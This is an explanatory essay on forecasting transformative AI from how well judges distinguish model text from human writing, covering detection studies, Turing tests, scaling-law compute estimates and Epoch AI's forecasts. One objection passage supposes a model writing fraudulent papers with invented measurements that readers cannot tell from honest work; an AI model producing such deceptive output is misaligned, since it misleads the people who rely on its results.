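| Judge | Average tokens read before feeling 90% sure | How often right at that point | Accuracy on a 77-token text |
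|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 13 | 90% | 99% |
| Slow by a factor of 10 | 157 | almost always | 99% |
| Notices one token in ten | 126 | 90% | 77% |
| Misreads 45% of tokens | 17 | 55% | 59% |

The misreading judge decides quickly and is badly overconfident. Feedback could teach this judge to be more cautious, but it would then need about 1,260 tokens to be right 90% of the time. So judges whose average update is one-tenth of the ideal size can need very different amounts of text. To reach a given accuracy on texts of fixed length, the slow judge needs no more text than the ideal judge, the inattentive judge needs 10 times as much, and the misreading judge needs 100 times as much.

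### Two estimates of the slowdown factor

Barnett and Besiroglu asked members of Epoch, the research organization where they worked, for their subjective estimates and averaged the answers. The result was a wide lognormal distribution with a 15th percentile of 9.85 and an 85th percentile of 289, which puts the median at about 53.

Liu based an estimate on data from an online game, which Jannai, Meron and colleagues describe in *Human or Not?* (2023). More than 1.5 million people chatted anonymously for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Each side usually sent four or five messages of at most 100 characters. Players were right 68% of the time overall, 73% when the partner was human and 60% when it was a bot.

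Liu reckoned that each side wrote 30 to 50 tokens and that players were right 60% to 70% of the time. He treated these accuracies as final odds of 6 to 4 and 7 to 3, which correspond to 0.41 and 0.85 nats of evidence. Dividing by the number of tokens gave 0.01 to 0.03 nats per token. An ideal judge would get 0.14, by his estimate for GPT-4, so the slowdown factor would be between 5 and 14. (The lower figure is really 0.008, and without the rounding the range is 5 to 17.)

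This calculation overstates how much evidence the players used. A judge who is 60% sure has 0.41 nats of evidence, but in 40% of such cases it favours the wrong source, which cancels much of the evidence from the other cases on average. Under the normal approximation, which accounts for this, 60% accuracy on a text of fixed length requires an average of only 0.13 nats in favour of the true source, and 70% requires 0.55. Over 50 and 30 tokens respectively, that is 0.0026 and 0.018 nats per token, which gives a slowdown factor between 8 and 55. If GPT-4's distance from human text is 0.08 nats per token, as the re-fitted scaling law implies, the factor is between 4 and 31.

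These ranges describe an inattentive judge. At 0.14 nats per token, an ideal judge would be right about 93% of the time after 30 tokens and 97% after 50, and a slow judge would do equally well. If the figure of 0.14 is roughly right, the players were not just slow.

But 0.14 may be far off for these bots. They ran on several models, including GPT-4 and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2, and Liu had a usable estimate of training compute only for GPT-4. The developers also gave the bots invented biographies and told some of them to use slang and make spelling mistakes. In about 26,000 chats with bots in which spelling came up, players identified the bot only 54.7% of the time. Jannai and colleagues suspect that the players noticed a mistake and concluded that a person was typing. If so, the players saw the evidence but misinterpreted it. Some human players also pretended to be bots, which lowered accuracy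 for a reason unrelated to any model's loss.

### Measuring the factor directly

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time by pressing a key, and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would be rewarded for speed and for accurate confidence, so about 90% of their answers should be right. The researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers read with the number an ideal judge needs. They predicted that the factor would stay constant when the test was repeated with other models.

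Rewarding judges for accurate confidence would undermine the paper's model of a slow judge, because a slow judge who learned to be right exactly 90% of the time when 90% confident would no longer be slow. The experiment could still measure how much evidence people lose through inattention and misreading, which is probably more useful to know.

Liu pointed out that to score the ideal judge, experimenters need the probability of each text under human authorship, which they can't get by counting because most phrases never occur in any collection. He suggested using two language models as the sources, perhaps one model at two temperatures, so that both probabilities are known exactly. Volunteers could pay a little play money to see each extra character and then bet on the source. Using two models would solve the scoring problem, but the experiment would then measure how well people tell models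 apart, and people have far more experience of human writing than of any model at a particular temperature.

Real judges' accuracy can also change as they judge more texts. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of news texts, readers became more accurate over their first 15 to 20 judgments. After about 30, they became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake", apparently from fatigue.

In January 2024, Liu still described the slowdown factor as unknown. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues measured a similar quantity, the gap between the information in a text and the information judges extract from it. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges saw one human answer and one AI answer to the same question, and had to identify either the human's or the AI's. Over 3,800 people served as judges,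 and GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged answers from their own generation of model.

A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. An ideal judge would be at least this accurate. Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, state that, in general, no judge working from a reduced version of a text can beat the best judge of the full text. They add that this rule doesn't determine how large the difference between the two judges is.

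Zhao and colleagues report each judge's sensitivity, a measure of discrimination that is zero at chance. Under the normal approximation, sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the evidence the judge uses. When the task was to find GPT-5's answer, people had a sensitivity of 0.77 and GPT-5 had 2.09, so GPT-5 used about (2.09/0.77)², or seven, times as much evidence. When the task was to find the human's answer, people had 0.27 and GPT-5 had 2.01, so GPT-5 used about 55 times as much. An ideal judge would do at least as well as GPT-5, so it would exceed people by at least these ratios. The second ratio is very uncertain because the 95% interval for people's sensitivity runs from 0.07 to 0.48, which puts the ratio anywhere from about 18 to more than 800.

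The two tasks are logically the same, since the answer to one gives the answer to the other. An ideal judge would do equally well on both, and so would a slow or inattentive one, but people did much worse when looking for the human. A constant slowdown factor can't explain that difference, and it also fits poorly with the change from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By the same calculation, the evidence in the measured features fell by a factor of about 2, while the evidence people used fell by a factor of 3 in one task and 17 in the other.

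Some of these results arose because judges linked a feature to the wrong source. When GPT-4 was asked to pick out the human's answer, it relied heavily on length, the most informative feature, but it took longer answers to be human when they were usually its own. Its sensitivity was −1.11, well below chance. People judging GPT-4's answers used length correctly. For GPT-5's answers, length was much less informative, and people relied weakly on several features, sometimes linking them to the wrong source.

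### Most readers are close to chance

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes research on how well people can tell AI text from human writing. Untrained readers already couldn't distinguish human writing from the output of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. In six later experiments with 4,600 participants, people were right about 50% to 52% of the time on self-descriptions of the kind used in online profiles. On poetry they scored 46.6%.

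Recent results are similar. In *Can Humans Tell?*, readers gave human and machine news texts almost identical ratings, even when the machine text came from open models with only 7 billion parameters. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes a test of 63 university lecturers on excerpts resembling German academic theses. The lecturers recognized 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

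Readers also tend to assume that a person wrote the text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) collected 856 judgments, of which 56.5% were correct, excluding "don't know" answers. Readers correctly identified 67.3% of the human posts and 43.0% of the altered ones. Readers started with odds in favour of a human, whereas the ideal judge in the slowdown calculation starts with even odds. The AI had rewritten existing posts, so some of the human author's content remained. Even an ideal judge would therefore have had less evidence than with posts the AI wrote from scratch.

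### Experienced readers can be very accurate

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found a group of readers who do far better. They collected 150 human nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro write a counterpart to each, with the same title and a similar length. Five people who regularly used language models for writing or editing judged all 300 articles without feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about one article.

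Four people without this experience judged the first 60 articles. They correctly flagged 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged 51.7% of the human ones, for an overall accuracy of 52.5%. On the same articles, the experienced readers flagged 92.7% of the AI ones and 4.0% of the human ones, for an accuracy of about 94%. Even if the inexperienced readers' true accuracy was 59%, about two standard errors higher, the experienced readers used about 50 times as much evidence by the normal approximation. The exact ratio is unreliable with only nine readers, but a single slowdown factor for "human judges" would hide very large differences between people.

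In their explanations, the inexperienced readers took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which particular words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. Despite being near chance, they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experienced readers' 4.39. We would expect this from judges who misread the evidence, whereas slow judges would have been accurate but unsure.

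Experienced readers can still misjudge whether a human wrote an article. One of the five experienced readers detected 93.3% of GPT-4o's articles even after paraphrasing, but only 16.7% of o1-pro's. When Russell and colleagues told o1-pro to make its articles sound more human, this reader detected none, because the reader relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author.

### Turing tests

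In a Turing test the judge can ask questions, which should help, because the answer to a well-chosen question can reveal more than ordinary text does. Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online Turing test, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. Players who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting AI.

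Their 2025 experiment was stricter. Each judge chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then had to choose the human. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a persona. They chose Llama 3.1 405B with a persona 56% of the time. Judges chose the models much less often without the persona.

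*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges on 557 pairs of transcripts from this experiment. The original human judges had judged 54.6% of these pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 77.9% correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 75.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, 89.4%. The automatic judges had only the finished transcripts and couldn't ask their own questions, so the transcripts contained a lot of evidence that the human judges failed to use.

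The overall figure for human judges combines two very different results. Judges were right 68.5% of the time against bots without a persona, which included the 1960s program Eliza, but only 39.9% of the time against bots playing an introverted, internet-savvy student. Slowness or inattention can't push accuracy below chance, so the persona must have made the bots show more of the signs that judges associated with people than the real people did.

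Experience seems to have mattered less here than with articles. Hager and colleagues report that judges' accuracy in the 2025 experiment was not consistently related to how much they knew about chatbots or used them. Russell's experienced readers had spent their time editing AI prose, which may not help much in recognizing a chatbot that writes like a student.

Under the slowdown model, longer texts should also be easier to judge. If an inattentive judge is right 61% of the time, four times as much text should raise that to about 71%. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) measured an accuracy of 61% on simulated group discussions and found no significant effect of length. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between length and accuracy, for people or for automatic judges. These results don't support the idea that people collect evidence at a steady rate, but they don't rule out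 a modest effect of length, and conversations of different lengths may differ in other ways.

### Automatic detectors

Automatic detectors are often better than people, but no detector is best on every kind of text. When bots had personas, GPTZero remained accurate, while Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 59.0% and GPT-5.5's from 93.4% to 57.6%. Both language models recognized Eliza every time, but GPTZero was right about it only 59% of the time, probably because Eliza's output doesn't resemble that of the language models GPTZero was built to detect.

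Russell and colleagues also compared their readers with detectors, and only Pangram, a commercial product, matched the majority vote of the experienced readers. Many others failed on the articles that o1-pro wrote under instructions to sound human. GPTZero detected 46.7% of them, and two open-source methods, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, detected 23.3% and 6.7%.

Specialized training seems to matter more than model size. *READER* (2026) presents a 1.5-billion-parameter detector that beat five much larger general-purpose models by 20% to 40% on the paper's own test set.

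An ideal judge would do at least as well as the best detector on every kind of text. The gap between people and the best available detector is therefore a minimum for how much evidence people miss, and better detectors can only raise that minimum.

### Why these accuracies don't give a slowdown factor

To calculate a slowdown factor from a detection study, we also need to know how well an ideal judge would have done, which depends on the divergence between the study's two sources. Developers haven't published a loss for most of the models in these studies. Even if they had, the loss wouldn't give us the divergence, because the models are post-trained and their loss on human text doesn't determine how far their output is from that text.

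The slowdown factor depends heavily on how far the model is from human text. Suppose readers are right 61% of the time on 200-token texts. By the normal approximation, they use about 0.0008 nats of evidence per token. The factor is then about 180 if the model is 0.14 nats per token from human text, and about 1,600 if post-training has left its output 1.25 nats per token away. That second distance is the median divergence Kishino and colleagues found between models and their further-trained versions.

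Prompts cause the same problem. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona made judges much more likely to pick it as the human, but it didn't change the model's parameters, and so didn't change its loss on any test text. The human source also varies, since a loss measured on web pages describes the model's distance from people who write web pages, not from volunteers chatting for five minutes.

A cleaner test would sample from an open base model at a temperature of 1 and use human texts of the same kind as those used to measure its loss. The model's exact probabilities would then be available, but the human probabilities would still have to be estimated with a better model, so the result would again be approximate.

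### Predicting text is a different skill

People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, the task these models are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text, showing them the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

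Part of the gap exists because people are unfamiliar with tokens, and it was much smaller for tokens that are whole words. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have an advantage because they store more general knowledge than people do. Someone who has never heard of a small town's mayor can't predict the mayor's name, however well they understand the article.

Accuracy ignores how the rest of the probability is spread, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, players saw two candidates, the true token and one that a small version of GPT-2 had generated, and said how likely each was compared with the other. If h(x) is a person's probability for token x, the probability of the true token y follows from these ratios:

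h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a small sample of tokens for each passage. People did worse than the small GPT-2. The estimate is rough, because it covers only 120 passages, assumes that everyone has the same probabilities, and penalizes people who are bad at expressing their confidence as a percentage.

If this game had used an ordinary reward for picking the true token, it would have been a one-token Turing test. Players could have used their knowledge of GPT-2's habits, and a player who thought its choices were indistinguishable from real text would have answered 50% every time. Shlegeris and colleagues changed the scoring so that the best strategy was to report how likely each token was in human text, whatever the player believed about GPT-2.

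A judge can be good at telling texts apart without being good at predicting them. An editor can know that a chatbot overuses "crucial" without being able to predict where the word will appear. Russell's experienced readers were almost certainly much worse than GPT-4o at predicting the next token of a news article, yet they recognized GPT-4o's articles almost every time.

Redwood Research concluded from its prediction study that even small models are superhuman at language modelling, and Barnett disagreed in an online discussion. He argued that a robot trained to imitate tennis players reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, not when it can predict their next muscle movement. For language, he proposed measuring when people can no longer tell a long generated text from a real one. The Redwood researchers replied that they wanted to compare people and models on the task the models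 are trained to do. This comparison matters for their research into how models work, because a model that predicts much better than people may use concepts that people don't have.

The two sides were concerned with different KL divergences. How well a model predicts human text depends on the divergence from human to model, while Barnett's test depends mainly on the divergence from model to human. A model can therefore predict human text better than any person and still write long articles that a human obviously didn't write.

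Another participant in the discussion objected that Barnett's test makes people perfect by definition, because nothing can be better than people at writing what people write. A single person also couldn't pass as a random sample of internet writers, because a judge who kept reading would learn that person's style. Barnett suggested narrowing the target, for instance to the articles of one author, but then no model could beat that author. A test of indistinguishability can show that a model matches human writers but not that it surpasses them.

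## The direct approach: from telling texts apart to a forecast

If no expert can tell a model's scientific papers from those of working scientists, the model can probably do much of the scientists' job. Barnett and Besiroglu used this idea to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They asked how closely a model would have to match human text for its papers to pass as human, then used a scaling law to estimate the compute, or computing power, needed to train such a model.

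### From a straight line to a scaling law

Barnett had tried a simpler method in 2021. He collected the best published results on eight language-modelling benchmarks and drew a straight line through each benchmark's results over time. He then noted when each line would reach Shannon's lower limit of 0.6 bits per character, which he treated as human-level performance. The dates ranged from late 2021 to 2035, and he concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s.

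He later decided that his target loss was too low. A model whose loss equals the entropy of human text predicts it perfectly, which no person can do. Under a scaling law, reaching this floor would also take infinite compute, whereas a straight line passes through the floor and keeps falling. The direct approach aims for a loss slightly above the floor and uses the judge to decide how far above.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered the direct approach as an alternative to the best-known forecast of the time, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparing it to biological quantities such as the computing power of the brain. Her six anchors spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu also complained that such models predict only the final result, so nobody can check them against earlier milestones.

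### Why imitation gives an upper bound

The approach assumes that if a model's work can't be told apart from people's work, the model is at least as competent as those people. Suppose an expert can't tell a model's software projects from those on GitHub by any test, including whether the code compiles and runs. The model must then program at least as well as the people who wrote the GitHub projects, because any lack of skill would show in its output.

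A model can match human performance without imitating humans. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no human would make. Reaching human performance may therefore take less compute than perfect imitation, so the compute for imitation is an upper bound on the compute for competence. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere suggests calling the result a conditional forecast of an upper bound, because it also depends on current scaling laws continuing.

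Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate the argument with chess. Suppose a grandmaster needs 250 moves, on average, to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so the model's play in a single game would usually pass as a grandmaster's. The compute used to train the model is then an upper bound on the compute needed to build a grandmaster-level program. They suggested testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go by comparing the predicted compute with the compute used to build successful programs.

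The assumption that an undetected model is competent depends on how good the judge is. Barnett and Besiroglu's definition of k-performance allows a judge with any tools and unlimited time, and a model would have to be very capable to go undetected by such a judge. But their calculation then divides by a slowdown factor with a median of 53, which describes a judge who misses nearly all the evidence. The method's estimate of the compute required falls as the judge gets worse. If readers did no better than chance, the slowdown factor would be infinite and any model would count as competent. The inexperienced readers in Russell's study were close to chance on articles by GPT-4o and similar models, but this doesn't show that those models could do the reporting behind a real article.

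### From a required length to an amount of compute

The calculation starts with the number of tokens a model should be able to write before a human judge recognizes the text as a model's. Barnett and Besiroglu averaged estimates from Epoch's staff and got a 15th percentile of 3,129 tokens and an 85th percentile of 141,714, which implies a median of about 21,000. Epoch AI explains that the staff had the length of a scientific paper in mind, because automating science seemed a likely way for software to transform the economy. It estimates that the average paper has about 5,600 tokens, so the median is nearly four papers long.

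Dividing 21,000 by the median slowdown factor of 53 gives about 395 tokens for an ideal judge. To reach 90% confidence, the ideal judge needs 1.758 nats of evidence on average, so the model can differ from human text by at most 1.758/395 = 0.0045 nats per token. This is about one-thirtieth of the 0.14 nats that Liu estimated for GPT-4.

The last step converts this distance into training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND FLOP. For any compute budget C, one combination of N and D gives the lowest loss. Putting that combination into the Hoffmann scaling law turns the size and data terms into a single power law, which Liu writes as

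distance from human text = 1070 / C^0.154.

The exponent is αβ/(α + β), where α and β are the two exponents in the original law. Solving for C gives (1070/0.0045)^(1/0.154), or about 10³⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model would need about five billion times as much compute.

The table repeats the calculation for the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of both inputs, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

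| Required length (tokens) | Slowdown factor 289 | Slowdown factor 53 | Slowdown factor 9.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,129 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |
| 21,000 | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³⁵ FLOP | 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
| 141,714 | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10⁴⁰ FLOP | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |

The top left figure is below the compute used for GPT-4, and the bottom right one is 20 orders of magnitude higher. If the two inputs are independent and the scaling law is exactly right, the middle 80% of the distribution spans 18 orders of magnitude, from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. That is hardly narrower than the range Barnett and Besiroglu criticized in Cotra's report. The direct approach has fewer inputs, but the small exponent magnifies any error in them. A tenfold error in the required length or the slowdown factor changes the compute by a factor of about three million.

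K-performance grows as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.154. Doubling the length of text a model could write undetected therefore takes about 90 times the compute, which Liu rounds to 100, whereas in a linear relationship it would take only twice the compute. Barnett and Besiroglu do describe the relationship as "linear", but the lines on their chart are straight because both axes are logarithmic.

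### How much the scaling law adds to the uncertainty

Barnett preferred to choose the slowdown factor by judging existing models. The reader estimates how long a text Chinchilla can write coherently about 90% of the time. Someone who thinks it can write a tweet but not a short blog post would pick a factor of at least 10 but less than 50, then follow the chart's line for that factor up to the length of a paper. This reasoning led Barnett to a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a "reasonable hard upper bound" of 10⁴⁰.

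A reader of his online post tried the same exercise with ChatGPT. It clearly passed at tweet length, probably passed at the length of a short blog post, and clearly failed at the length of a research paper, which suggested a factor between 25 and 75. The exercise is quick, but it tests whether the text seems to make sense rather than whether a judge can identify its source, and a perfectly coherent chatbot answer can be easy to recognize.

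The constants in the scaling law affect the forecast as much as the judge does. To represent uncertainty about them, Epoch AI's version draws each one from a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both exponents. The median case above falls from 10³⁵ to about 10³⁰ FLOP if both exponents are one standard deviation higher, and rises to about 10⁴² if both are one standard deviation lower.

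However, varying the constants separately exaggerates this uncertainty, because they have to fit the measured losses jointly. Lowering both exponents by one standard deviation, with the other constants unchanged, raises the formula's predicted loss for Chinchilla from 1.94 to 2.64 nats per token, which is higher than any reasonable fit to the data would give. It would be better to sample whole sets of constants that fit the training runs about equally well.

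The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues changes the formula to about 2700/C^0.178. Distances fall faster with compute under this law, so doubling the length takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90, and the median case drops to between 10³² and 10³³ FLOP. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, found a similar change when it put the new constants into a copy of Barnett and Besiroglu's notebook. In its *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024), the median requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and the median arrival date moved from 2054 to 2044.

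### From compute to dates

The distribution gives some probability to amounts of compute that developers have already used. Barnett's first version implied about a 12% chance that transformative AI had already arrived. He didn't think this was bad for a model built without looking at the outcome, but the report includes a correction.

Barnett and Besiroglu account for the absence of transformative AI so far by treating its arrival as a random event that becomes more likely each year as training runs grow. A more obvious correction would be to delete the probability below the largest training run at the time, about 10²⁵ FLOP, and rescale the rest. They rejected this because it doesn't lower the probability just above 10²⁵ FLOP. If 10²⁵ FLOP has produced nothing close to transformative AI, 2 × 10²⁵ probably won't be enough either.

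In Epoch AI's version, the yearly rate at which transformative AI arrives is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.3, and reaches one when the largest run matches the requirement. The update then uses a simplified history of eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. The chance of getting through this history without transformative AI would be about 22% if the true requirement were 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 95% if it were 10³⁰. The update therefore removes most of the probability near 10²⁵ and hardly affects the higher values.

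In July 2023 Epoch AI added a second correction, because the method gives an upper bound and a forecast needs a central estimate. The correction multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, by 5/7. A requirement of 10³⁵ becomes about 1.4 × 10³², which is roughly 700 times smaller. Epoch AI justifies the direction of this change by arguing that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if deep learning remains the main method, but it doesn't explain how it chose the fraction 5/7.

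The model compares the result with a projection of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. The projection assumes that the largest training run in 2023 cost $61 million. At 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spending then roughly triples each year until it reaches a set share of world output. This growth in spending adds about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms and chips add roughly another half. At one order of magnitude a year, effective compute would reach 10³² FLOP around 2030.

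This rough calculation comes close to the published result. Epoch AI gives a median arrival date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. It cautions that these aren't its researchers' overall views and that the model only extends past trends. The model also gives a 10% chance of arrival by 2025. No change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution had happened by then, but this is only weak evidence against the model because it gave such a low probability.

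Other published medians from the same model are later, at 2036 in runs from 2023 and 2033 in the runs that Convergence Analysis describes. Part of the change came in October 2023, when Epoch AI raised its range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91% to 146–246%. It switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones.

Convergence Analysis also tested the inputs for judge speed and required length. Assuming judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved the median from 2033 to 2076. Making the required length ten times longer moved it to 2057. Changes in the other direction had little effect, because the forecast is corrected for the fact that transformative AI has not yet arrived, which prevents the median from moving much earlier.

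### The forecasting tournament

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the model with forecasts from a tournament the institute ran in 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. They had predicted spending on the largest training runs and progress in algorithms, so Hadshar could use their forecasts in place of Epoch's values for these inputs and keep the rest of the model unchanged.

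| | Epoch's 2023 inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly progress in algorithms (orders of magnitude) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2070, from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070, from the forecasters themselves | | 3.75% | 16% |

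Slower growth in spending was the biggest reason for the later dates, closely followed by slower progress in algorithms. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, well below Epoch's estimate of what had already been spent by 2023. One team reasoned that a shortage of text would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, but Liu estimates that GPT-4 used about 34 times as much training compute.

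Even with the forecasters' own inputs, the model gave transformative AI a far higher probability than they did. They may have doubted that enough compute would produce it, which is an assumption of the model. They were also answering a stricter question, about a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. A language model that writes excellent papers might not cause such growth for decades, or at all.

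### The cost of a paper-length imitation

Liu used the same law to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. He assumed a slowdown factor of 10 and a judge who stops at odds of 10 to 1. Under these assumptions, GPT-4 could write about 170 tokens, or 150 words, before the judge recognized it. A typical paper has about 4,000 words, 27 times as many, so a model that could imitate one would need about two billion times GPT-4's compute. Liu took GPT-4's training cost to be $10 million, so he estimated that training the larger model would cost $2 × 10¹⁶, about 200 years of world output.

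The assumed cost of GPT-4 is probably too low. Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million, based on an estimate for GPT-4. Its price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar gives a similar cost of $50 million for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-4 cost $61 million, imitating a paper would cost more than 1,000 years of world output.

The re-fitted scaling law has a much larger effect in the other direction. It puts GPT-4 closer to human text and reduces the compute needed for each further improvement, so the paper-length model needs only about nine million times GPT-4's compute. At $61 million for GPT-4, that would cost about five years of world output. Correcting the curve fit changes the estimate by a factor of 200, so the estimate is weak evidence about what is affordable.

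Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would not be just a scaled-up GPT, but would need, for example, better data or a better architecture. He calculated that scaling a GPT to that level would take 110 years, even if the world economy grew by 2% a year and half its output went to the project. His calculation holds the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms constant, while Epoch AI's model allows both to improve.

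The two forecasts are closer than they appear, and both can be right. Liu's paper-writing model needs about 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is at the upper end of Barnett's central range. Liu takes this enormous compute requirement as proof that developers will find another way, while Barnett treats it as the most compute they could need.

### Objections and Barnett's replies

When Barnett presented the approach online, one reader objected that important papers go beyond everything written before them, so a model with a low loss on existing papers might only be good at repeating known ideas. Barnett replied that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts, and that GPT-3.5 already wrote original poetry. Poetry is weak evidence against the objection, because a poem doesn't have to be correct.

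A better reply is that the allowed distance is small. Suppose the new idea in a 5,600-token paper takes up 50 tokens, and a model's loss on those tokens is 2 nats per token higher than a perfect predictor's. This adds 100 nats over the whole paper, or 0.018 nats per token, which is about four times the 0.0045 allowed in the median case. A model that met the requirement would therefore have to predict ordinary new ideas far better than this one does.

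The reply doesn't apply to rare breakthroughs. If one paper in a thousand contains a major discovery, and the model's total loss on such a paper is 1,000 nats too high, the average loss increases by only 0.0002 nats per token. The model could meet the requirement without ever producing such a discovery. Another reader proposed a more direct test of giving a model only the information available to Newton and seeing whether it could find equivalent laws of motion.

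Research also requires experiments. One reader pointed out that scientists spend so much on equipment because they can't check their ideas against reality just by reading. Barnett agreed, and said he was trying to predict when models would reason as well as people over long texts. He said even this might not have a large economic effect straight away. He considered it questionable to assume that transformative AI would soon follow such models, although the forecast makes that assumption.

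This objection also weakens the argument from indistinguishability. A judge who sees only a paper can't tell a plausible invented measurement from a real one, so a model could write worthless, fraudulent papers that no reader could distinguish from honest work. Barnett assumed that the papers were of high quality and not fraudulent, but the judge's test can't guarantee this. The inference from text to competence is much stronger for computer code and mathematical proofs, because the judge can check them without repeating an experiment.

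The scaling law comes from web text, not scientific papers, so it is also unclear what the extra compute would improve. Developers have probably already trained on nearly all the papers they can get, as one reader noted, so larger runs would mostly add other kinds of text. Average loss could keep falling because the model was getting better at predicting text such as recipes and football reports, even if it was not getting better at predicting scientific papers.

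The required length is the hardest input to defend. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest it may be a larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law. As another reader observed, an equation that describes a law of nature can be shorter than a tweet, but finding it may take years. A paper likewise leaves out the project's failed attempts and abandoned ideas. The length of the finished text is easy to measure, but there is no strong reason to think it matches the length of the reasoning behind it.

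### The record since GPT-4

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, was trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Under the Hoffmann law, this increase should let a model write 1.6 times as much text as GPT-4 before a judge recognizes it as a model's, or 1.8 times as much under the re-fitted law. The predicted gain is smaller if part of the compute went into reinforcement learning instead of text prediction.

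Over the same period, the tasks that AI systems could complete became much longer. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes, 61 times as long, for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after Grok 4. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Lowering GPT-5's value by the full 20% would still leave about a 50-fold increase.

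The horizon has kept growing. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, more than 270 times GPT-4's. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact ratio is unknown.

Increasing k-performance 61-fold would take about 400 billion times as much compute under the Hoffmann law and about 10 billion times as much under the re-fitted law. Better algorithms account for little of the difference. At Epoch AI's default rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, they would have multiplied effective compute by another factor of ten between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The combined 250-fold increase would raise the predicted length only 2.3- to 2.7-fold.

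The two measures have different units, so this doesn't directly contradict the scaling law. METR measures a task by how long it would take a person, while k-performance counts the tokens a judge reads. A four-hour programming task may change only 50 lines of code. A model can also complete METR's task in a way that no human programmer would, which would help a judge tell its work from a person's. But Barnett wanted to predict when models could reason reliably over long stretches, and METR's horizons are much closer to that than any measure of imitation. On this evidence, the ability has grown far faster than the law's predictions for k-performance.

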